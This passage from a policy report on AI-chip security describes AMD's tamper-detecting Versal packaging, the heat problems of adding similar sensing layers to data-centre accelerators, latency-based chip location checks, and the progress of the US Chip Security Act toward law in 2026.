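AMD, however, has put physical tamper detection directly onto a processor. In November 2026 it described tamper-resistant versions of its Versal devices, chips that combine ordinary processor cores with circuits the customer can configure. AMD bonds a second piece of silicon containing sensors to the back of the chip. If somebody disturbs this layer, the device will not boot.

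The back of the chip is a sensible place for the sensing layer. Advanced chips usually sit face down in their packages, with the wiring underneath and bare silicon on top. Infrared light passes through silicon, so an attacker in a laboratory can remove the lid and use a laser to read or disturb the circuits from behind. The attacker would now have to get through the sensing layer first, which is much closer to the circuits than the wall of any housing.

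This is evidence that a large chip maker can build tamper detection into a chip's package, without a mesh-lined box around the board. A Versal device also checks its sensing layer before it starts, so tampering can stop the chip itself from working. In the original flexHEG design, an owner who disconnected the guarantee processor might still have a usable accelerator. The Versal protection is only as strong as the startup check, which an attacker might try to defeat with a voltage attack like the one on secure boot.

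A data-centre accelerator is a much harder case because it gives off far more heat than a typical Versal device, and most of that heat leaves through the back of the chip, where the sensing layer would go. Silicon conducts heat well, at roughly 150 watts per metre per degree. By the formula used earlier for the copper wall, a silicon layer 0.1 millimetres thick would make a 1,200-watt B200 only about half a degree hotter. But bonding that layer with a film of ordinary polymer glue 0.01 millimetres thick would add about 38 degrees. An accelerator version would therefore need a bond that conducts heat well over a much larger area, and it would have to survive years of heating and cooling without a false alarm.

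An accelerator also has stacks of memory beside the processor and very fast connections to other chips. A layer on the back of the processor would not stop an attacker from tapping those connections, so they would need encryption or a larger enclosure. The layer is added during packaging, so it counts as integrated hardware, which has a longer schedule.

The purpose also differs. The buyer of a tamper-resistant Versal device, like the owner of a payment module, normally wants the protection to work, because it keeps the buyer's own designs and keys safe if someone else gets hold of the equipment.

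### The Chip Security Act

In the United States, smuggling created the most immediate pressure for new chip hardware. Representative Bill Huizenga and seven colleagues from both parties introduced H.R. 3447 in the House on 15 May 2025, according to the U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025). The bill directs the Commerce Department to set standards for "chip security mechanisms". Its findings, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *Chip Security Act* (2025), refer to people who want to "access, divert, or tamper with" advanced chips. The findings also suggest that better security could allow more flexible export controls and larger shipments to partner countries, similar to the bargain CNAS had proposed to chip firms.

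The original bill focused on chip location. According to PolicySoup's *H.R. 3447 (119th) Bill Overview*, covered chips would need a mechanism for verifying their location before export. Companies with export licences would have to report credible signs of diversion or tampering, and the government would spend a year assessing further mechanisms. As summarised, the bill would not require anti-tamper hardware, though the assessment might cover it.

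A chip can prove roughly where it is by answering a message quickly. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with its secret key and returns. The signal cannot travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the answer arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sent the number, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, because the signal had to travel there and back. The owner can delay an answer to make the chip seem further away, but cannot make it seem closer. Ansari cites an estimate that a software-only system would need several dozen servers and cost less than a million dollars over several years.

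Physical protection matters for location checks because the server locates the key, not the chip itself. A smuggler who extracted the key could leave it in a small device at the approved address and ship the accelerator to China. An enclosure that erased the key when breached would prevent this. It would not have to destroy the accelerator, because the government would notice the missing answers, though the smuggler would still have a working chip. Ansari rates software-based location checks as feasible in the near term, but puts hardware versions with strong tamper resistance in the same "requires R&D" category as flexHEG.

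The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026 (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). The committee's version is broader than a location requirement. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its definition, which covers software, firmware or hardware mechanisms as well as a "physical security mechanism". Periodic audits at the buyer's site would also count. The Commerce Department would choose among the options and have to impose a requirement within a year of the bill becoming law.

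A tamper-evident seal could probably qualify as a physical security mechanism, but the bill would not require one. The mechanism has to show whether a chip has been illegally diverted, using techniques "feasible and appropriate on such date of enactment". On a plain reading, this rules out an initial requirement for an accelerator enclosure that still needs years of research. Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that periodic audits need not be random, so an owner could prepare for them. This would weaken seals too, since an owner who knows the date of a visit has time to repair a broken seal or report the chip as lost.

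In *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office estimated in May that carrying out the committee's version would cost the government 12 million dollars in appropriated spending between 2026 and 2031. That is close to the bottom of the cost range for the whole flexHEG programme, but it would pay for administering a rule and would not be enough to fund significant development of new anti-tamper hardware.

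In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's location-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, later said that Nvidia's representatives had told him the company could track its chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his account from MIT Technology Review. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. Foster's account concerns only tracking, not whether Nvidia could quickly build a tamper-proof accelerator.

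By early December the bill was close to passing but was not yet law. On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it and two other export-control bills to the annual defence bill, Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. His was the last approval congressional leaders needed to add the three bills. Faisal writes that the chip security bill would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad. If it becomes law in December 2026 with the committee's one-year deadline intact, the Commerce Department would have to impose the requirement by December 2027.

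On 30 November Nvidia announced that foreign neoclouds, companies that rent out AI computing power, would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software needs no new hardware and can track processors for US government audits. It could help find chips that go missing from a known customer, but it does not stop a chip from working after a smuggler has removed it from the monitored data centre.
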